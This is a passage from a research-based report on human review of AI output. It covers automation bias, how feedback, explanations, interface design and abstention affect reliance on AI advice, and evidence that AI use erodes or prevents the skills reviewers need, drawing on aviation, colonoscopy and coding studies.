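After a tutorial showed people their mistakes, their estimates of their own scores were off by 1.1 questions instead of 1.7. But among people who had underrated themselves, the share of correct answers fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that these people came to feel superior to the AI. Unusually high scores also tend to fall on a second test even without a tutorial, which may explain much of the drop.

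#### What readers infer from an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an AI model's answer by how it reads. They showed participants questions with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They also recorded the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which participants couldn't see.

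The models' confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models are right. There is no obvious reason, though, to think readers have become better at judging which answers are right.

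In the multiple-choice experiments, readers could also choose their own answer. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. But the AI was right on about half of the questions overall, so the answers readers disagreed with were less reliable than average. Readers could sometimes sense a problem that they couldn't fix. A generalist in that position should flag the answer for a specialist rather than try to correct it.

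### Choosing people who review well

If reviewers differ widely in skill, an organisation may gain more by choosing them carefully than by urging them all to concentrate. Several recent studies examine which traits matter.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. This group got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80%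 of the time.

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following the chatbot's wrong answers. In the first of the three experiments, people one standard deviation above average in trust had about three and a half times the odds of following them. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had odds about three-quarters lower. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, also did better when the chatbot was wrong, partly because they consulted it less. In the second experiment, neither fluid intelligence nor need for cognition was reliably linked to following the chatbot, but both were protective when Shaw and Nave pooled all the experiments.

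These traits may not help with other kinds of review. Anyone who can solve the puzzle can see that the chatbot is wrong, and fluid intelligence helps people solve puzzles, but it may not help them review a tax opinion. People also judged advice better when they earned money for right answers and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of wrong advice under those conditions, compared with 20% otherwise, and they also rejected less of the right advice.

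Skill at working with AI seems to be partly separate from skill at the task. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found this in data on 667 people who solved problems alone and with AI. People who were better at working out what others think and know, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but not alone. This could matter for choosing people to direct AI systems, but its relevance to reviewing is less clear because the study measured success at solving problems. Riedl and Weidmann also found that moment-to-moment changes in how well people took another's perspective affected the quality of the AI's replies, so at least some of the benefit comes from prompting the AI well.

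Reflective habits may also matter. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a field experiment in which access to a language model improved consultants' creative work, particularly for those who planned and monitored their own thinking. Creative work is a different task from catching errors, though, so the result may not carry over to reviewers.

#### Testing reviewers on the task itself

Face matching shows why an organisation might test people directly rather than rely on their traits or job titles. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues found that passport officers were no better on average than students at telling whether two photographs showed the same person. Some officers were very accurate and others were poor, and neither experience nor training explained the difference.

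People also review the matches that facial-recognition software proposes. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared how they and six algorithms judged the similarity of faces. The high scorers agreed with the algorithms most. In *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (CU Boulder Today, 2026), David Dobolyi said that having a human in the system does not by itself solve the problem, and that people need testing on the task just as AI models do. The study did not test whether selecting reviewers by their test scores reduces errors.

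Someone who does well on a general ability test may still make the same mistakes as the algorithm if they see faces in much the same way. The selection test should therefore include pairs of faces that the organisation's own system has got wrong. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that accuracy also depends on the race of the viewer and of the face, so the pairs need to resemble those the reviewer will see at work.

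The same approach should work for other kinds of output if someone can establish which items are wrong. The test has to include correct items too, or a candidate could get full marks by rejecting everything. It also needs enough planted errors to distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. Suppose one candidate catches 44% of errors on average and another catches 60%. With ten planted errors, the weaker candidate will do at least as well as the stronger one about three times in ten. With 50, this happens only about one time in 16.

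## Can training or interface design improve reliance on AI?

Besides choosing able reviewers, an organisation can train the ones it has or change how a system presents its output. Researchers have tested many ways to do both. Most change how often people follow AI advice, but few make people much better at telling good advice from bad.

### How people with AI compare with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, of the AI alone, and of people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

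| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The figure for creating comes from only 34 of the 370 measured effects, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Reviewers decide whether to accept or reject an output, so the less favourable figure, the one for deciding, is more relevant to them.

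Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, reviewers working outside their field, who will often be less accurate than the AI, would also be worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

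In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (−0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes, but the agreement with the earlier result is reassuring.

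### Finding out who was right

One possible reason for the poor results is that participants rarely had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only ten of the studies gave that feedback in any condition.

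People working with AI did somewhat better with feedback (0.12, against −0.17 without), although the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better than either alone (0.30), but that estimate comes from 24 measured effects and is also compatible with no gain.

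Berger and colleagues warn that none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who gave feedback may have chosen different tasks or participants, so the pattern doesn't establish that feedback caused the better results. Shaw and Nave's experiment with reasoning puzzles, described in the previous section, provides more direct evidence that feedback helps people handle both right and wrong advice. But it combined feedback with payment, and the answer to a puzzle is usually easy to understand once somebody reveals it.

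Many reviewers get no such feedback. A badly drafted clause may cause no trouble for years, and even then nobody might connect the trouble to the review. An organisation could create feedback by mixing old cases with known outcomes into reviewers' work and telling them afterwards how they did.

### Following more advice or choosing better

An interface can raise accuracy just by making people follow a good system more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75% of cases. People followed 67.8% of its right advice with one interface and 77.4% with another, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Overall, their accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by $d'$ calculated from the same rates, hardly changed (0.31 and 0.38), and they would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice.

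Remedies that make people more suspicious have the opposite problem. Suppose the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and a warning makes people reject an extra share $x$ of wrong advice and an extra share $y$ of right advice. The warning improves accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,x > a\,y.$$

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a warning improves accuracy only if the increase in the share of wrong advice people reject is more than nine times the increase in the share of right advice they reject. For example, a warning that gets people to reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice will lower accuracy if they also reject three points more of the right advice. It may still be worthwhile where accepting wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

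### Training with real failures

People seem to learn more from seeing a system fail than from hearing that it might. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, where it gave no alarm for two of ten faults.

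During the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it). The first group had apparently learned as much from a single failure during the test as the second had learned from the training.

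The lesson didn't carry over to another kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students had seen wrong diagnoses in training. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention when the aid was silent. So a lawyer who has seen an AI system invent court cases may learn to look up every citation and still not look for cases it left out. Training should include each kind of failure that matters.

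Students who had experienced failures during training also looked up about a third more information while nothing was wrong. The extra checking matters little in a simulator, but it could take up much of a reviewer's day. The experiment was small, with 23 students in the analysis, and didn't test whether they would reject correct diagnoses.

Even careful checking didn't always help. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the information they needed to recognize that it was wrong.

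### Instructions, accountability and AI literacy

Telling people to check is one of the easiest remedies to apply, but also one of the weakest. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulated aircraft described earlier, alone or in pairs, with an aid that gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them.

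| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Can verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, and learned about both errors | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Neither displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction nor adding a second crew member made a difference, and none of the measures reduced omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, which is fair if "prevent" means eliminate. But explaining the errors cut commission errors by about a third, a useful gain for a short lesson. Skitka's comparison covered only omission and commission errors, so it doesn't show whether the students also ignored correct instructions more often.

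Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable and found no significant effect. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were accountable. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for, since a reviewer who answers for the number of documents approved per day has little reason to check more.

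Teaching people about a system's limits has had modest effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated how much they trusted an AI system's verdicts on 15 skin lesions. Some had first seen examples of the system's high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions or both. Another group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the verdict a lot. The examples made no reliable difference to how well people's trust matched the system's performance. Learning about the weakness did, but only on some measures.

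Trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants never found out which verdicts were right. They only rated their trust, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected more wrong verdicts or more right ones.

Courses in AI literacy have a broader aim, and their effect on reviewing is mostly unknown. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model for science problems, at least in the short term. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training afterwards scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire, but not significantly higher on its questions about recognising AI persuasion. That study was about persuasion rather than catching errors. Higher literacy scores are weak evidence of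 better reviewing, since people who claim to understand AI well can still misjudge their own work with it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* recommends measuring what people do as well as what they report.

### Explanations

Explanations added little to the benefit of AI advice in a review of 33 studies, although many designers have hoped they would help people catch more errors. The review, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covered studies in which people chose between fixed options. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help (4,589 participants), but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without explanations (7,706 participants).

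Even the small gain may be exaggerated. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it pointed to important features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer.

An average effect near zero can hide changes that cancel out. In the experiment with law school admission questions mentioned earlier, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people who hadn't used AI before barely distinguished between right and wrong advice. When given written explanations, they switched from a wrong answer to right advice in 76.7% of cases, and from a right answer to wrong advice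 in 73.3%.

Explanations can work better when they make an error easier to see. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues make this case in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), using experiments in which people solved mazes with AI help. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and against what they stand to gain. Checking the answer means solving the maze if an AI system only names the exit, but if it draws the route, anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. The drawn route works much like the certificates described earlier, and it should help people confirm right answers as well as reject wrong ones.

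A layperson has to know the tax rules to check a page of fluent reasoning about a tax question, so the explanation saves them little work and may simply persuade them. A quotation from the relevant rule, with a link to the source, would at least give them something to compare the reasoning with.

Partial explanations, such as highlighting the relevant words, leave some of the reasoning to the person in the hope that they will think harder. The evidence that this works is thin. When Chen and colleagues had people judge tutors' praise, written reasoning significantly increased acceptance of the AI's wrong verdicts. Highlighting did not, but it didn't reduce over-reliance either. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, highlighting seemed to improve people's judgement slightly.

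### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some interfaces make people think before they can copy an answer, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, which made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and also concludes that engagement matters for reliance but has a downside.

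Later results are less encouraging. Judging first did not help the physicians who listened to heart sounds. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people recruited online whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, people could choose whether to see its answer, and looked at it for about a quarter of the pairs. The same people also did the task with the answer always shown. When they had the choice, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and perhaps slightly better on pairs it got wrong, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

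In another experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer. The table gives the results per 1,000 pairs, of which the AI got 925 right.

| | AI's answer shown with the photographs | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, person wrong | 56 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 21 | 28 |
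| Person right | 923 | 932 |

People who decided before seeing any AI advice agreed with more of the AI's errors, although deciding first was meant to protect them from wrong advice. They also rejected fewer of its correct answers. In 19 of the 28 shared errors, the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI. The interface showed nothing in those cases, so they had no reason to look again.

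People handled open disagreements with the AI quite well. Based on the published percentages, they switched to its answer in about 59% of disagreements where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. They told right advice from wrong much better than people in the hotel-review experiment did. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more right advice. That describes how people responded once they saw the advice, but the totals in this experiment suggest the opposite. Both patterns are uncertain because the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant and each person saw only three wrong AI answers with each interface.

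An organisation that uses this method should still get a second review of some cases where the reviewer and the AI agree. Deciding first also requires a reviewer who can produce an answer without the AI. Someone who can't read a heart recording or draft a tax opinion can commit to little beyond the list of expected points suggested earlier.

### Showing uncertainty

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying AI confidence made no significant difference on average, although in principle it should help people follow the AI in the right cases.

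People can find numerical scores hard to use. Kokje and colleagues also tested a similarity score. Anything above 60% counted as a match, so a score near 60% meant a close call. People who could request the score did so for only 12.6% of pairs, apparently when they already doubted the AI's answer. Seeing the score only on request made them follow the AI less often but didn't help them pick the right answers to reject, and they did worse on pairs where the AI was right.

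Expressing the AI's uncertainty in words may work better. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. Both results are promising for people reviewing answers outside their field, because they can understand these phrases without knowing the subject.

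Wording that conveys a model's confidence helps only as far as that confidence tracks its accuracy. If a model is confidently wrong, an accurate report of its confidence will mislead the reader. If it hedges every answer, readers can't tell which ones need checking.

### Systems that decline to answer

A system can also abstain, meaning that it withholds advice when its confidence is low. In the insurance example used earlier, the AI is right on 95% of car claims and 65% of flood claims, and the reviewer is right on 75% of each. A reviewer who accepts all the AI's advice is right on 80% of claims overall. If the AI gives no advice on flood claims, the same reviewer judges those alone and is right on 85% overall, without having to work out where the AI is weak.

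That gain depends on the reviewer's knowledge. An outsider who is right on only half of the flood claims would score 72.5%, worse than if the AI had answered everything. If the reviewer is such an outsider, the cases that the AI declines should go to a specialist instead.

When an AI sometimes declines to answer, this can also change how people treat the advice it does give. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment with personal finance decisions, declining to answer made an AI adviser more persuasive to people who rated their own skills highly. Among everyone else, acceptance of its later recommendations fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the drop was not statistically significant. These less confident people may have wanted the help they didn't get, or seen the adviser as less capable because it declined to answer.

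In this experiment, the researchers used only correct advice and withheld it at random, to separate people's reactions to abstention from any improvement in the advice. The results therefore concern only the acceptance of correct advice. They don't show that the self-rated experts became better judges, because those experts might have accepted more wrong advice too.

### Reviewers outside their field

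Few of these experiments resemble a professional reviewing work from another profession. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and many of the tasks, such as solving mazes or comparing faces, require no professional knowledge. The closest tests are those in which laypeople rated verdicts on skin lesions or answered medical questions, and the finance experiment, which included people with little confidence in their financial skills. Of these, only the medical-question experiment clearly showed that a remedy reduced acceptance of wrong answers. None tested whether broad knowledge makes a remedy work better.

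Results from online workers may not transfer to professionals. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Professionals may know more, have more at stake or take the work more seriously, but the analysis can't separate these explanations.

Outsiders may do better when they divide the work with AI than when they have to judge all of it. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start. Their average result was positive (0.22) but far too imprecise to establish a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, studies with some division of labour had significantly better results, though they may also have differed in other ways.

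For example, an AI system could extract waiting times from thousands of records, while a hospital manager checks a random sample against the originals and decides which delays matter most to patients. The manager can do both without medical training, but deciding whether a particular patient could safely have waited longer would require a clinician.

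## Does using AI erode the skills needed to oversee it?

Training and better interfaces help only as far as reviewers have skills to draw on. People have mostly acquired those skills by doing the work themselves, and AI now does much of that work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factory and aircraft automation more than four decades ago.

### The ironies of automation

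*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with engineers who consider the human operator unreliable and so automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, which is usually watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long time just watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. They also have to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation does.

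Knowledge also fades unless people use it often. Bainbridge argues that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. They probably won't understand or remember much of what they learn in a classroom without practice.

People are bad at monitoring, as Mackworth's experiments had shown. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task", since the company may have installed the computer precisely because human judgement wasn't good enough.

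Some of this applies less to people who review documents, because they can take an hour to look something up, while an operator may have only minutes. But a lawyer who no longer drafts contracts will also forget things she knew from drafting them. Bainbridge relied on earlier studies and did no experiment of her own, so her paper left open how quickly people lose skills and which ones they lose. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

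### Lost, never acquired or wrongly learned

An accountant who stops preparing tax returns may gradually lose the skill, and a trainee who has always had AI prepare them never acquires it. Another trainee asks the AI to explain the rules, gets a wrong explanation and believes it.

The accountant can probably recover with some practice, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The trainee who never prepared a return has no skill to relearn and may not know what is missing. The misinformed trainee is in the worst position to review returns. If the same AI prepares returns using the wrong rule, she will approve its mistakes, and she will reject correct returns that other people prepare.

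There is some evidence that people pick up errors this way. In a 2023 study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, participants classified images of tissue samples for an invented disease, with advice from an AI system that made a systematic error. They kept making the same error when they later worked without the advice. The studies below concern the other two problems, losing a skill and failing to acquire one.

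### Pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with and without its automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with computers that handle navigation. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids turned off.

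The pilots could still handle the aircraft well. When they flew by hand towards the airport, they left their assigned course in only one of 48 assignments, though they strayed from their assigned speed more often than with the autopilot (15% against 8%).

The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Only one got through the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

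The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Five didn't check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who checked also strayed. Noticing a problem was evidently easier than working out what it was and acting in time.

Casner and colleagues tested these pilots only once, so there are no earlier scores for comparison. The pilots may never have been much better at diagnosing faults, although most recalled thorough training in it. The results fit a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They had kept their hand-eye skills, but their cognitive skills, including memory for procedures, had declined significantly.

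Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the simulated flights also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. If so, attentive reviewers of AI output might keep their skills too. But distractible pilots might make more errors even in an aircraft without a computer, so the correlation may not reflect skill loss.

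### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence from medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help find growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

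| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in unaided examinations was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

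A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), cautioned that the heavier workload might have affected the findings. The centres had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so nobody can check whether they hurried.

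Lost skill alone does not easily explain the third row of the table. Even when using AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them may have become worse at working without AI. But busier clinics or a different mix of patients would also lower detection both with and without AI. Measurements from similar centres that hadn't yet introduced AI would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

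Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues themselves reject time alone as an explanation for the fall, because they think such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that period. They think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors were looking less carefully but could still recognise a growth, and the remedy would be different. The researchers call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work under both arrangements in random order.

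### Learning with an AI assistant

Two recent projects avoided this problem by running randomised experiments on people who were learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a GPT-4o-based AI assistant that could write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

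The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged about 65%. (Anthropic, which ran the fellowship behind the study, reports 67% for the group without AI, but the difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percentage points.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code, and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug by running into errors and fixing them. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

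Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
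| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. The gap may well be because asking for explanations preserves learning. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Copying the code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so just spending longer on the code doesn't seem to help.

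The quiz came straight after the tasks, and participants earned $150 however much they learned. The study can't show what happens over months on the job, where people return to the same tools and have more reason to understand them.

Developers can run their code to see whether it fails, but people who read about a subject have no such test. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 people to compare learning from AI summaries with learning from web search. Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that in most of them, people researched a topic such as growing vegetables using either a chatbot or ordinary Google links, then wrote advice to a friend. The chatbot users felt that they had learned less, and their advice was shorter, less factual and more generic. In one experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know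 the source rated the AI-based advice as less helpful and less trustworthy, according to a press release reprinted by Price (2025) in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*.

The difference remained when both groups saw the same facts, so it didn't come only from the chatbot giving people less information. Adding web links to the chatbot's answers didn't help, because people who already had a summary weren't motivated to open them. Links alone may therefore not be enough to make reviewers check sources.

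But participants who gave short advice may have known plenty and not bothered to write it down. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. The experiments also did not test whether people could spot an error about growing vegetables.

### Are the lost skills still needed?

Losing some skills does little harm. Few people regret being slow at long division, and code reviewers rarely need to remember exact syntax. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search.

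AI can also teach. *The calculator analogy* describes four large meta-analyses from 2025 that linked the use of language models in education to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomised trials, found that personalised learning aids based on language models raised students' knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations (12 studies, 955 students). The review rates the certainty of that evidence as very low, and the results varied so much that a similar study could find anything from substantial harm to a very large benefit.

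These results don't necessarily contradict the coding experiment. Students who use AI to study are trying to learn, whereas Shen and Tamkin told their participants to finish as fast as they could. Much office work is closer to the experiment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled learning experiments repeatedly find that AI can improve immediate performance while leaving people no better, or even worse, at working without it. It also reports that the outcome depends heavily on how people use the AI.

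Losing a skill matters for oversight only if reviewers use that skill. They can do without long division, but they need a sense of how large a number should be. Experience drafting contracts helps them list what a good contract must contain before they read one. People practise looking up what independent sources say whenever they search the web, and an AI summary removes much of that practice.

On this test, the losses look worse than the reply suggests. The pilots could still steer, which the autopilot normally does for them, but had more trouble with navigation and faults, which they are supposed to supervise. The developers who used AI fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill closest to catching errors. Code reading, which reviewers also need, suffered least, though the breakdown by type of question was exploratory. A reviewer could ask an AI system to do the debugging as well, but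 the developers who mainly did that scored lowest of all, so they would have been poorly placed to notice its mistakes.

### Where will future reviewers come from?

In many professions, juniors learn by doing routine work that a senior colleague corrects. If AI does the routine work, the organisation still gets the output, but its juniors lose the practice. The effect on the number of specialists would appear slowly.

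Suppose a profession has 100 specialists, 4% of whom retire each year, and four trainees a year normally replace them. If trainees start relying on AI so heavily that only two of the four become specialists, the number left after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = 50 + 50 \times 0.96^{t}.$$

That is 91 after five years, 83 after ten and 72 after twenty. The halving is an invented figure, but the delay doesn't depend on it. For the first few years, almost all reviewers would still have learned without AI, and the quality of review might look fine.

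Ordinary workplace data could miss the problem for the same reason. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that current data on AI use are much better at showing how people apply the skills they already have than at showing whether newcomers are acquiring any. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and none of the studies above could establish that.

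Generalists may face a different difficulty, because AI makes it easy to work in many fields without spending long in any of them. The experiments with AI summaries suggest that people learn less from the summaries than from reading the sources. The consultants in Wiles and colleagues' study didn't improve their technical knowledge by doing data science with ChatGPT. *Reimagining plant science training in the era of generative artificial intelligence* cites a study in which students who knew little about a topic learned less with language models than students who already knew a lot. Many teaching methods may produce the same gap, but it should still concern anyone who hopes to use AI to enter an unfamiliar field. A generalist who has done unaided work in a few fields will probably be a better reviewer in those fields than one who has supervised AI in twenty, though nobody seems to have tested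 this.

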